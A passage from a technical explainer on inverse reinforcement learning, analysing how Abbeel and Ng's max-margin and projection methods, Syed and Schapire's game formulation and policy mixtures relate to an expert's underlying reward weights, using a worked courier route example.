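Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of leftover ambiguity merely representational. They consider an expert who faces many tasks, each with its own environment and a known task reward added to the expert's private reward. Two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. Rescaling is no longer harmless here, because doubling the private reward but not the task reward can change which policy is optimal.

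A subtler change to the rewards is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose we add a bonus c(s) to the reward in each state s and subtract the discount factor γ times the expected bonus in the next state. Each subtraction cancels the bonus that arrives one step later, leaving only the starting state's bonus. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies. But the subtracted amounts depend on the transition probabilities and γ, so the cancellation generally fails if the observer keeps these rewards and changes either one.

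Within the rider's range of 1:4 to 4:1, weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) both rank the main road first, but they rank different routes second. If the main road closed, a rider with the first weights would take the highway and a rider with the second would take the back streets. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that share only their best policies, as these do, from rewards that rank all policies in the same order. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that ambiguity matters because rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

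### When only one weighting fits

The argument so far assumes that the expert is at a corner of the attainable set, which is not always true. Suppose the rider chooses a speed instead of one of four routes, and the best available combinations of time saved (x) and safety (y) lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1, with x and y both positive. The rider can also reach any point between the curve and the axes. An optimal expert chooses (0.6, 0.8).

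Every point on the curve has the form (cos θ, sin θ), with value w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ. At the best point, the derivative of the value with respect to θ is zero, so −w₁ sin θ + w₂ cos θ = 0. Substituting cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8 gives w₂/w₁ = 0.8/0.6. The weights must therefore be proportional to (0.6, 0.8), and only their scale is undetermined.

This is a serious objection to any blanket claim that an expert's totals cannot reveal the weights. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) uses the general version of the argument. If the attainable set has a smooth boundary, the expert's weights must point outward at right angles to the boundary at the expert's totals, and there is only one such direction at each point. But this information comes from the shape of the attainable set and the assumption that the expert is optimal,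 and a learner's success in matching the totals adds nothing to it.

Smoothness is a strong condition. Haug and colleagues call it a technical assumption that only their proofs need, but their model has finitely many states and actions, so its attainable set is a polytope, which has corners. They use smoothness to prove that when the true reward depends on something the learner cannot observe, an optimal expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner could propose. Without smoothness, this result can fail. In the four-route example, a rider with weights (0.9, 0.1) takes the highway, which looks optimal to a learner who can observe only time saved. Even the quarter circle has corners at its ends, and an expert at (1, 0) could have any non-negative weight on time saved and any zero or negative weight on safety.

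Whether a point on a curve identifies a single weighting also depends heavily on the expert being exactly optimal, because value changes very little near the best point. If we scale the weights to length 1, an expert at (0.6, 0.8) loses 1 − cos α when the weights point α degrees away from (0.6, 0.8). If we allow a loss of 0.01, or one per cent of the best value, the weights can point up to about 8 degrees away on either side. The weight on safety could then be anything from about 1 to 1.8 times the weight on time saved, where exact optimality gave 1.33.

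A polytope with many corners can come close to a smooth curve. With ten options spaced 10 degrees apart along the quarter circle, the cone at each option between the two ends is 10 degrees wide. With 91 evenly spaced options, it is 1 degree wide. Even two well-placed alternatives can narrow the cone considerably. Suppose the main-road rider could also have taken streets scoring (0.88, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.88), but never did. The ratio of the weight on time saved to the weight on safety must then lie between 4:5 and 5:4, and the cone shrinks from 62 degrees to about 13.

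A rejected alternative narrows the cone only if it would have been better than the expert's choice under some of the weights that remain. A street scoring (0.5, 0.5) is worse than the main road under every weighting in the cone, so rejecting it rules none of them out. With more features, the alternatives also have to constrain the weights in more directions. For fifteen features, the direction of w can vary in fourteen independent ways, and a cone that is narrow in thirteen of them may still be wide in the fourteenth.

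Removing an option widens the cone. If the courier firm bars its riders from the highway, choosing the main road no longer shows that w₁ ≤ 4w₂. The cone grows to about 121 degrees and now includes (1, −0.5), the weights of a rider who dislikes safety. An observer who doesn't know about the ban would wrongly exclude those weights. The width of the cone therefore depends on the particular problem and has to be computed from the options the expert really had.

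*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights that the data allow. For the main-road rider, about 19% of weight pairs drawn at random between −1 and 1 are consistent with the rider's behaviour. Brown and Niekum point out that such random draws become unreliable with many features. They also found that the volume can be misleading. If an expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the consistent weights must satisfy an exact equation, so the volume falls to zero even if the weights can still vary in many dimensions.

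## How do the max-margin and projection methods arrive at their weights?

The cone of consistent weights usually contains many weight vectors. Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms each calculate one vector at a time from the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the policies found so far, and neither searches the cone.

### The loop and the max-margin weights

Both algorithms need the expert's feature expectations μ_E, a model or simulator of the environment, and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any given weights. Abbeel and Ng then run this loop:

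1. Pick a starting policy at random and compute its feature expectations, μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Choose a weight vector w by comparing μ_E with the feature expectations found so far.
3. Stop if the remaining distance to the expert is at most ε.
4. Find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

The expert's weights w* affect the loop only through μ_E. Two riders who both take the main road every day therefore give the algorithm the same input, and from the same starting policy it will produce the same weights for both. If the riders' actual weights differ, the algorithm must be wrong about at least one of them.

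The *max-margin method* chooses the weights in step 2 by solving an optimisation problem:

maximise t

subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Here t is the margin by which the expert beats the best of the learner's existing policies under the weights w, and the solution is the w that makes t largest. Abbeel and Ng describe this step as guessing the reward that the expert is optimising. The limit on the length of w involves squares, so the problem needs a quadratic programming solver.

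A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. The expert's totals get the label +1, and the totals of every policy found so far get −1. The max-margin weights are the unit vector perpendicular to the separating plane.

The margin also has a simple geometric meaning. Let x be any weighted average of the totals found so far. The expert's smallest lead over the individual policies cannot exceed the lead over their average, w · (μ_E − x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that lead is at most ‖μ_E − x‖. The tightest limit comes from the average closest to the expert, which we can call x*. The vector pointing from x* towards μ_E reaches this limit, so as long as the expert lies outside the convex hull of the totals found so far,

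w = (μ_E − x*) / ‖μ_E − x*‖.

The max-margin weights are therefore the *residual*, the expert's totals minus the totals matched so far, rescaled to length 1.

### The projection method

The *projection method* needs no quadratic programming solver. It keeps a single running point μ̄, which starts at μ⁽⁰⁾. After each new policy, with feature expectations μ_new, it makes two updates:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), where α = (μ_new − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂²

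w ← μ_E − μ̄.

The first update moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ_new. The second sets the weights equal to the residual, this time without rescaling.

Each weight is the amount of a feature that the expert collects minus the amount that the learner has collected so far, so it is negative when the learner has collected more. A feature that the expert hardly values can therefore have a large weight if the learner's policies collect much less of it than the expert does.

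We can apply the projection method to the rider who always takes the main road, whose feature expectations are μ_E = (0.8, 0.8). As before, the first component is time saved and the second is safety.

| Starting totals | First weights | Best option | Second weights | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2), a mix of options | (0.2, 0.6) | Main road | | |
| (0.2, 0.6), a mix of options | (0.6, 0.2) | Main road | | |
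| (0, 0), no delivery | (0.8, 0.8) | Main road | | |
| (1, 0), highway | (−0.2, 0.8) | Back streets | (0.3, 0.3) | Main road |
| (0, 1), back streets | (0.8, −0.2) | Highway | (0.3, 0.3) | Main road |

A learner who takes the highway on 60% of days, takes the back streets on 20%, and stays at home on the rest has totals of (0.6, 0.2). This learner is 0.2 short of the expert on time saved and 0.6 short on safety, so w = (0.2, 0.6). Under these weights the main road is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64, the back streets 0.6 and the highway 0.2, so the algorithm picks the main road and matches the expert exactly. The learner who starts from totals of (0.2, 0.6) also ends up on the main road, but with weights of (0.6, 0.2). The expert is the same in both runs, but the first run's weights suggest that safety matters three times as much as time saved, and the second run's weights suggest the reverse.

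Different starting policies can produce any ratio strictly between 1:4 and 4:1. Starting from (0.6, 0.7), for example, gives 2:1, because that policy falls short of the expert by 0.2 on time saved and 0.1 on safety. Weights that lead directly to an exact match lie in the cone, since the expert's totals are the best attainable under them, but the starting policy determines where in the cone they lie.

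The run that starts from the highway first produces weights outside the cone. The highway saves more time than the main road, so the residual for time saved is −0.2, as if the expert disliked saving time. The back streets are best under these weights. The line between the highway and the back streets passes closest to the expert at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.3) as the new weights. Under them the main road is worth 0.48 and the other two routes 0.3 each, so the next round matches the expert. The equal weights come from the positions of the highway and the back streets, and the method would have given the same weights for a rider whose true weights were 3:1.

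### The weights as a gradient

In their 2020 paper, Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection method is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the set is the attainable set, and the function is half the squared distance to the expert:

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖₂².

The gradient of h, the direction in which h increases fastest, is x − μ_E. At the running point μ̄, the negative gradient is μ_E − μ̄, which equals w. Each Frank–Wolfe round finds the point of the attainable set furthest in this direction, then moves part of the way towards it. Finding that point means finding the best policy for the reward w · φ(s), and the projection formula gives the step length that most reduces the distance to μ_E. Zahavy and colleagues note that, despite its name, the projection method never has to project anything onto the attainable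 set.

The gradient also explains why the loop makes progress. Let d be the current length of the residual and D the largest distance between two attainable points. If the expert's totals are attainable, the best policy under w is worth at least as much under w as the expert's, so its totals lie at least d beyond μ̄ in the direction of the residual. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the closest point on the line from μ̄ to those totals reduces the squared distance from d² to at most d²(1 − d²/D²). This argument requires the weights to point from μ̄ towards the expert's totals, but not to resemble w*.

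Other optimisers reach the same totals through different gradients. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps", which reduce the share of earlier policies that no longer help. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of roughly with 1/ε². This version closed the distance faster than the plain one on a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs each. The two versions could give a user different weights for the same expert.

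Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, identify the max-margin method with a "fully corrective" variant of Frank–Wolfe, which in every round looks for the best mixture of all the policies found so far. They infer that it should converge faster than the projection method and cite Abbeel and Ng's experiments as confirmation. However, Abbeel and Ng reported that the two methods converged at similar speeds over 40 runs on their large grid, with the projection method slightly ahead.

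The two methods can produce different weights once the learner has found three policies. Suppose an expert takes the main road on half of all days, takes the highway on a tenth and makes no delivery on the rest, for totals of (0.5, 0.4). Starting from no delivery, the projection method goes through these rounds:

| Running point | Weights | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | Main road |
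| (0.45, 0.45) | (0.05, −0.05) | Highway |
| (0.5045, 0.4054) | (−0.0045, −0.0054) | No delivery |

For the first two rounds, the max-margin method's weights point in the same directions as the projection method's. The max-margin method then has three sets of totals that form a triangle containing the expert's totals, so it finds an exact match and stops. The projection method continues, and by its third round both weights have changed sign. It produces non-zero weights in every round until it stops, even though the expert's totals are in the interior of the attainable set, where only zero weights are consistent.

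### After an exact match

When the projection method matches the expert exactly, the residual is zero and so are the weights. Every option then has the same value.

After the run from (0.6, 0.2), the max-margin problem has many solutions. The learner's list contains the starting policy and the main road. The constraint for the main road is w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_E + t, so t cannot exceed 0. The constraint for the starting policy is 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ t. Every weight vector of length at most 1 with 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 0 therefore solves the problem, and these vectors fill half of the unit disc. The solver may return any of them, including (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0), and (0.9, −0.2), the last of which makes the highway better than the main road.

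In the run that starts from the highway, the list also contains the back streets. Comparing the expert with the two rejected routes narrows the consistent weights from the half-disc to the 62-degree wedge. But the observer could have made both comparisons without running the algorithm.

Weights that explain the final policy have to come from an earlier round, as they did when Abbeel and Ng reported the weights that had generated each selected driving policy. Those weights describe the residual before the policy was found, so they depend on the policies the algorithm had already tried.

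### Changing the units

The residual also depends on how the designer scales the features. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue that Abbeel and Ng's method requires the designer to know even the correct scales.

Suppose the observer records time saved on a scale from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, and again starts from the mix that gave (0.6, 0.2). The starting totals are now (0.3, 0.2) and the expert's are (0.4, 0.8), so the first weights are (0.1, 0.6). If the weights reflected real preferences, the weight on time saved would have doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 to keep its effect on the reward the same. Instead, it halved along with the residual.

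The change is large enough to alter the search. Under the new weights, the back streets are worth 0.6 and the main road only 0.52, so the algorithm tries the back streets first. The next residual has a ratio of 8:3, which leads the algorithm to the main road. In the original units, this ratio is 4:3, whereas the run with the original scale gave 1:3. Both runs have the same rider, starting policy and available routes.

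Rescaling a feature does not affect the cone in this way. If the observer converts the inequalities to the new units, they allow the same preferences as before.

### Noise in the expert's totals

So far the observer has known the expert's totals exactly. Now suppose that the scores in the table are long-run averages and that daily traffic moves the rider's actual scores a little. The rider still takes the main road every day, but the observer's average over a month is slightly off. With the original scale and a start from (0.6, 0.2), the projection method gives these results:

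| Estimated totals of the expert | Weights that select the main road | Residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.80) | (0.20, 0.60) | (0, 0) |
| (0.82, 0.81) | (0.22, 0.61) | (0.02, 0.01) |
| (0.81, 0.82) | (0.21, 0.62) | (0.01, 0.02) |
| (0.79, 0.78) | (0.19, 0.58) | (−0.003, 0.001) |

The final residual changes from 2:1 to 1:2 when the estimate moves by just 0.01 on each feature. In the last row, the weight on time saved is negative. More recordings would shrink these residuals towards zero, but their direction would still depend on the remaining noise.

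The weights that select the main road hardly change from row to row because the distance between the starting policy and the expert is large compared with the noise. This stability is a poor reason to report them, since a different starting policy would change them completely, as the earlier runs showed.

The estimates (0.82, 0.81) and (0.81, 0.82) also lie outside the attainable set, so no policy can match them. Abbeel and Ng note this possibility in a footnote, and in their longer proof they show that the algorithm converges to a small ball around the estimate that overlaps the attainable set. In the example, the main road is the closest attainable point to both estimates and the best option under both residuals, so further rounds select it again. If ε were 0.01, the loop would never satisfy its stopping rule, because the remaining distance is about 0.022.

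Zahavy and colleagues add that the step length α must stay between 0 and 1 when the expert's totals are estimates. For the estimate (0.82, 0.81), the formula gives a step of 1.025, which overshoots the main road and lands on (0.805, 0.815), totals that no policy has. The residual would then be (0.015, −0.005), with a negative weight on safety. Limiting the step to 1 puts the running point back on the main road and gives the residual in the table.

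### The weights as an opponent's move

Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights. The apprentice's payoff is the lead over the expert under those weights:

w · μ − w · μ_E.

The opponent minimises this payoff by choosing weights that emphasise whatever the apprentice does worse than the expert. If the opponent can choose any weights in the 2-norm ball, its best reply to the apprentice's current mixture is the residual, rescaled to length 1. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) describes the projection method as a game in which the opponent always plays its best reply.

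Syed and Schapire allowed only weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1. Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, starts with equal weights on all k features and runs for a fixed number of rounds T. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Score each feature i by G(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4, which is higher when the new policy collects more of the feature than the expert does.
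3. Multiply the weight on feature i by β raised to the power G(i), where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

Since β is less than 1, a feature with a higher score loses more of its weight. Weight moves towards features on which the latest policy falls short. At the end, the apprentice picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

For the main-road rider, equal weights select the main road in the first round. Both features then match the expert exactly, so they get the same score and the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5) for the rest of the run.

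The weights do change when the expert always takes the highway. The apprentice again starts on the main road, which scores 0.2 lower than the highway on time saved and 0.8 higher on safety, so the algorithm shifts weight from safety to time. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the apprentice takes the main road for the first 474. The ratio of time weight to safety weight then passes 4:1, the highway becomes the best option, and the weights stop changing. The algorithm would finish just above 4:1 whether the expert's true ratio was 5:1 or 100:1.

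An optimal strategy for the opponent is somewhat more informative than these individual moves. When no policy can do better than the expert under every permitted weighting, the value of the game is zero, and a weight vector is optimal for the opponent exactly when it makes the expert's totals the best attainable. Zahavy and colleagues call the problem of finding such a vector inverse reinforcement learning. However, every permitted vector in the cone is equally good for the opponent. For the main-road rider under Syed and Schapire's rules, this includes every weight on time saved from 0.2 to 0.8. In the 2-norm ball, the zero vector is also optimal.

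A designer can add a rule for choosing among these strategies. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) adds a penalty for moving away from a prior guess at the expert's costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Without the penalty, the method is the ordinary apprenticeship game. The penalty makes the selection deliberate, but if several cost vectors explain the behaviour equally well, the choice among them depends on the prior guess.

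Syed and Schapire used the game mainly to get better performance. Their limit on the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method. With fifteen features, estimated expert totals and the tolerance ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 used earlier, their formula gives about 11,000 rounds and Abbeel and Ng's proof gives about 52,000. Neither figure is a good guide to practice, since Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments used 30 rounds.

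Their driving experiment shows how much assumptions about the weights can affect the result. The simulated motorway had three lanes and three speeds. The three features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
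|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts' collision and off-road rates. The multiplicative-weights apprentice improved on both experts because its weights could never reward a collision or leaving the road. After watching the bad expert, it had the same collision and off-road rates as an apprentice with no expert to watch. This restriction on the weights is useful for training a driver, but it rules out the correct answer in advance for an observer who wants to know what the bad expert was trying to do.

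Syed and Schapire suggest that designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces the value of the game to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

### The weights as a classifier

The support vector machine chooses weights that separate the expert from the policies found so far. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore describes the weights as a classifier. In his description, Hugh is the human expert, Eva is the program that looks for a classifier to distinguish Hugh from every earlier policy, and Arthur is the reinforcement learning program that looks for a policy Eva would classify as Hugh. Christiano considers both "reward function" and "classifier" reasonable names for w, but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

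His example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn to do so. Collecting a star then reliably identifies a human player, so Eva may give it a large weight even if the human hardly cares about stars. Arthur, trained to collect stars, may end up with very few points even if he could have scored as high as the human. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover this failure because it assumes that the learner can find the best policy for any weights. In the noisy rider example, the learner similarly could not reach the estimated totals, and a residual remained.

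Christiano proposes solving this by having the expert look at the classifier and change the demonstration. If collecting stars distinguishes the human from the program, the human stops collecting them, and Eva has to find another difference. With a linear classifier, the expert may be able to read the coefficients directly. The weights are informative here because they show how the demonstration differs from what the program can do.

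More recent imitation methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network but keep the same contest. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes a game in which the learner chooses a policy and a discriminator chooses a function that separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains how to train the two in turn. The discriminator learns to label recordings as expert or learner, and the learner is rewarded when the discriminator labels its recordings as expert.

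Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) still use the residual in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. They set w to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's and recompute it throughout training, so they need no separate program to search for a reward. They call w a "witness" because it defines the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the expert. With a single demonstration per task, their method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors across ten simulated control tasks. The features are also learned from data, so an entry of w need not correspond to a recognizable quantity such as speed or safety.

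A discriminator also has an equivalent of the zero residual. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that in generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method of this kind, an optimal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.5 to both the expert's and the learner's behaviour. A reward computed from that output is the same for all of this behaviour, so it reveals no trade-offs.

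## What does a mixture of policies say about the expert?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return weights and, usually, several policies. A *mixed policy* picks one of these policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. The probabilities of picking each policy don't necessarily describe the expert. If an algorithm returns half highway and half back streets, the rider may not divide the days that way or like the two routes equally.

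### Why the algorithms return several policies

In each round the algorithm finds the best policy for one set of weights, which normally puts it at a corner of the attainable set. The expert's totals may lie elsewhere. The max-margin loop stops once no permitted weights give the expert a lead of more than ε over every policy found so far. Abbeel and Ng restate this as a guarantee about the whole list: for every w of length at most 1, at least one policy i satisfies

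w · μ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ w · μ_E − ε.

Which policy in the list does at least as well as the expert can depend on the weights w. Suppose the expert is a rider with totals of (0.5, 0.5), and the list contains the highway, (1, 0), and the back streets, (0, 1). The rider's value is always halfway between the values of the two routes, so one of them is at least as good. The highway is better under weights of (0.9, 0.1), and the back streets are better under (0.1, 0.9). Neither route's totals are close to the rider's, and someone who doesn't know the weights can't tell which route to use. Abbeel and Ng suggest either mixing the policies or asking a designer to pick one.

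### A single draw at the start

Let λᵢ be the probability of drawing policy πᵢ. Then

μ(mixture) = Σᵢ λᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | the draw is πᵢ ] = Σᵢ λᵢ μ(πᵢ).

The first equality splits the average by which policy is drawn. The second holds because, once πᵢ is drawn, the learner behaves as if πᵢ were the only policy.

If the learner draws a policy again at every step, the second equality generally fails. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) calls this a step mixture, and calls it an episodic mixture when the policy is drawn once per episode. Suppose a courier passes two junctions. Turning left at both leads to one customer, turning right at both leads to another, and one turn each way leads to a dead end. A courier who always turns left delivers every parcel, as does one who always turns right, or one who tosses a coin before setting out to choose between those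 two policies. A courier who tosses a coin at each junction hits a dead end half the time.

### How the algorithms find the probabilities

After the max-margin loop, Abbeel and Ng solve one more problem:

minimise ‖μ_E − Σᵢ λᵢ μ⁽ⁱ⁾‖₂ subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1.

Squaring the distance makes this a quadratic programme without changing the solution. For the rider at (0.5, 0.5), a mixture that takes the highway with probability λ has totals (λ, 1 − λ). The squared distance is 2(λ − 0.5)², which is smallest at λ = 0.5. The programme uses only the expert's totals and the list of policies, not the expert's weights or daily choices.

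The projection method can track the probabilities as it runs. Zahavy and colleagues added a line that gives each new policy probability α, the step length, and multiplies all the earlier probabilities by 1 − α. Syed and Schapire give each of their T rounds probability 1/T. In the 10,000-round example with an expert who always takes the highway, the apprentice took the main road for the first 474 rounds. The final mixture therefore takes the main road 4.74% of the time, a percentage that only measures how long the algorithm needed to shift its weights.

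Sometimes the probabilities agree with the expert's habits. The expert in the previous section with totals of (0.5, 0.4) took the main road on 50% of days, took the highway on 10% and made no delivery on 40%. If the max-margin method starts from no delivery, it finds these same three options, and the quadratic programme returns exactly these percentages. If it starts from the highway, it finds the back streets and then no delivery, and the programme returns 50% highway, 40% back streets and 10% no delivery. Both mixtures match the totals, so an observer who has only the totals can't tell which one describes the expert.

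### Carathéodory's theorem

A long run can produce many policies, but the mixture needs at most one more policy than there are features. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. For the driving simulator's fifteen features, sixteen policies are enough, although a starting policy and 30 rounds could produce 31. For the rider's two features, three are enough.

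The proof also shows why the probabilities need not be unique. Suppose a mixture uses more than k + 1 policies.

1. Look for adjustments cᵢ, not all zero, with Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢ μ⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0. These are k + 1 linear equations in more than k + 1 unknowns, so a solution exists.
2. Add a multiple of the adjustments to the probabilities. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the mixture's totals do not change.
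3. Increase the multiple until one probability reaches zero, and drop that policy. Repeat until at most k + 1 remain.

For the rider's four options, one set of adjustments is +0.6 for no delivery, −0.8 for the highway, −0.8 for the back streets and +1 for the main road. Starting from half highway and half back streets, larger multiples give these mixtures:

| Multiple | No delivery | Highway | Back streets | Main road |
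|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.625 | 37.5% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

Every row has totals of (0.5, 0.5), as does every mixture in between. But if the expert's totals are at a corner and only one policy on the list produces them, an exact match must give that policy all the probability.

### Three riders with the same totals

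Now add a fifth option, a park route that scores 0.5 on both time saved and safety. Three riders have average totals of (0.5, 0.5):

- One takes the park route every day.
- Another takes the highway on half the days and the back streets on the other half.
- Another takes the main road on 62.5% of days and makes no delivery on the rest.

A manager could easily tell the three apart, since one stays at home three days out of eight. The projection method receives the same input for all of them, and its answer depends on where it starts.

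| Starting policy | First weights | Best option | Step α | Mixture returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | (−0.5, 0.5) | Back streets | 0.5 | Half highway, half back streets |
| No delivery | (0.5, 0.5) | Main road | 0.625 | 62.5% main road, 37.5% no delivery |
| Park route | (0, 0) | None needed | None | Park route every day |

The method can return the park route only if it starts there. The point (0.5, 0.5) is in the interior of the attainable set, so no non-zero weights make any of these riders optimal. The search for the best policy will therefore never select the park route.

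The probabilities do not measure how strongly a rider prefers each route either, even when the rider is optimal and really mixes routes. Such a rider is indifferent between the routes, as in the earlier edge case, so any other proportions would be just as good. A rider who takes the highway on 90% of days and the main road on 10% has weights in the ratio 4:1, and so does a rider who does the reverse. If the mixture is not optimal, the proportions must come from something other than maximising the weighted sum, such as habit or the weather.

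### Mixtures that are worth choosing

This argument depends on value being a weighted sum. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which handles several rewards at once, also study values that are non-linear functions of the reward totals. With such values, a mixture of policies can be strictly better than any policy in it. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for fairness measures that favour balanced outcomes.

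*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains how to build such mixtures, using a result from *Constructing Stochastic Mixture Policies for Episodic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009). If value depends on average totals and never falls when one of them rises, a designer who has a best policy for every possible weighting can maximise value by mixing those policies. The designer should mix only neighbouring policies, because other mixtures fall short of the best attainable totals. The highway and the back streets are not neighbours, since the main road lies between them. Mixing them equally gives (0.5, 0.5), while the main road alone gives (0.8, 0.8). Feature matching can still return this mixture because it tries to match the expert's totals, however poor they are.

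With a non-linear value, the proportions can even reveal a preference exactly. Suppose the highway and the back streets were the only options, and the rider cared about long-run averages according to

a · log(time saved) + (1 − a) · log(safety),

where a is between 0 and 1. Taking the highway on a fraction λ of days gives a · log λ + (1 − a) · log(1 − λ), which is largest when λ = a. A rider who took the highway on 70% of days would have a = 0.7. I think this is the best case for treating mixing proportions as preferences, but it requires the rider's actual proportions and a value function that Abbeel and Ng's linear assumption excludes.

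### When a day is worth its smaller score

The guarantee that matched totals mean nearly equal value also fails when value is not linear. Suppose a day is worth the smaller of its two scores, perhaps because the customer will not accept a delivery that is either late or reckless. Each day on the park route is then worth 0.5, while each day on the highway or the back streets is worth 0 because one of its scores is 0. A learner who mixes the highway and the back streets equally matches the park rider's totals exactly but earns a value of 0.

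The loss depends on the period over which the rider judges the scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. A company that processes thousands of videos may care about average power use and delay, so its value depends on average totals. A patient treated once cares about the outcome of that treatment. The harm from a car crash depends on the force of that impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. The three ways of calculating value always agree when value is linear but can disagree otherwise.

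Suppose a run for the rider is a month of 30 working days, without discounting, and value is the smaller of the two scores. The table gives the average value per day when the rider applies this rule to long-run averages, to each month's totals or to each day.

| Behaviour | Long-run averages | Each month | Each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park route every day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highway or back streets, one draw a month | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
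| Highway or back streets, one draw each morning | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Main road (62.5%) or no delivery (37.5%), one draw a month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row equals the first only because the main road and no delivery each have two equal scores, so taking the smaller score changes nothing. A firm that needed some deliveries every month would still object to a rider who might stay home for a whole month.

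*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar reversal. Value there is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, so maximising it is the same as maximising their product. Mixing two lopsided actions equally gives average totals with a product of 25, compared with 16 for a balanced action. But in any single run, each lopsided action gives a product of only 9, so the balanced action is better for someone who cares about each run, even though no weighted sum would select it.

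Mertens and colleagues criticise existing methods for usually optimising for only one time period when several can matter in the same problem. For example, a worker exposed to a toxic substance can be harmed by one day's dose, a month's total or years of low exposure, and a responsible employer has to consider all of them.

Mixing can also be unacceptable for reasons unrelated to average performance. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixture that picks one policy with probability 0.65 and another with probability 0.35, and on average beats a third policy on both objectives. But the paper warns that such variable behaviour may be inappropriate for some problems. The 2014 survey gives the example of a doctor who flips a coin to decide a patient's treatment.

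### Turning a mixture into one policy

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to replace the single draw with a *stationary policy*, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Let xʲ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s, called its *occupancy measure*. The new policy is

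π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼ xʲ(s, b),

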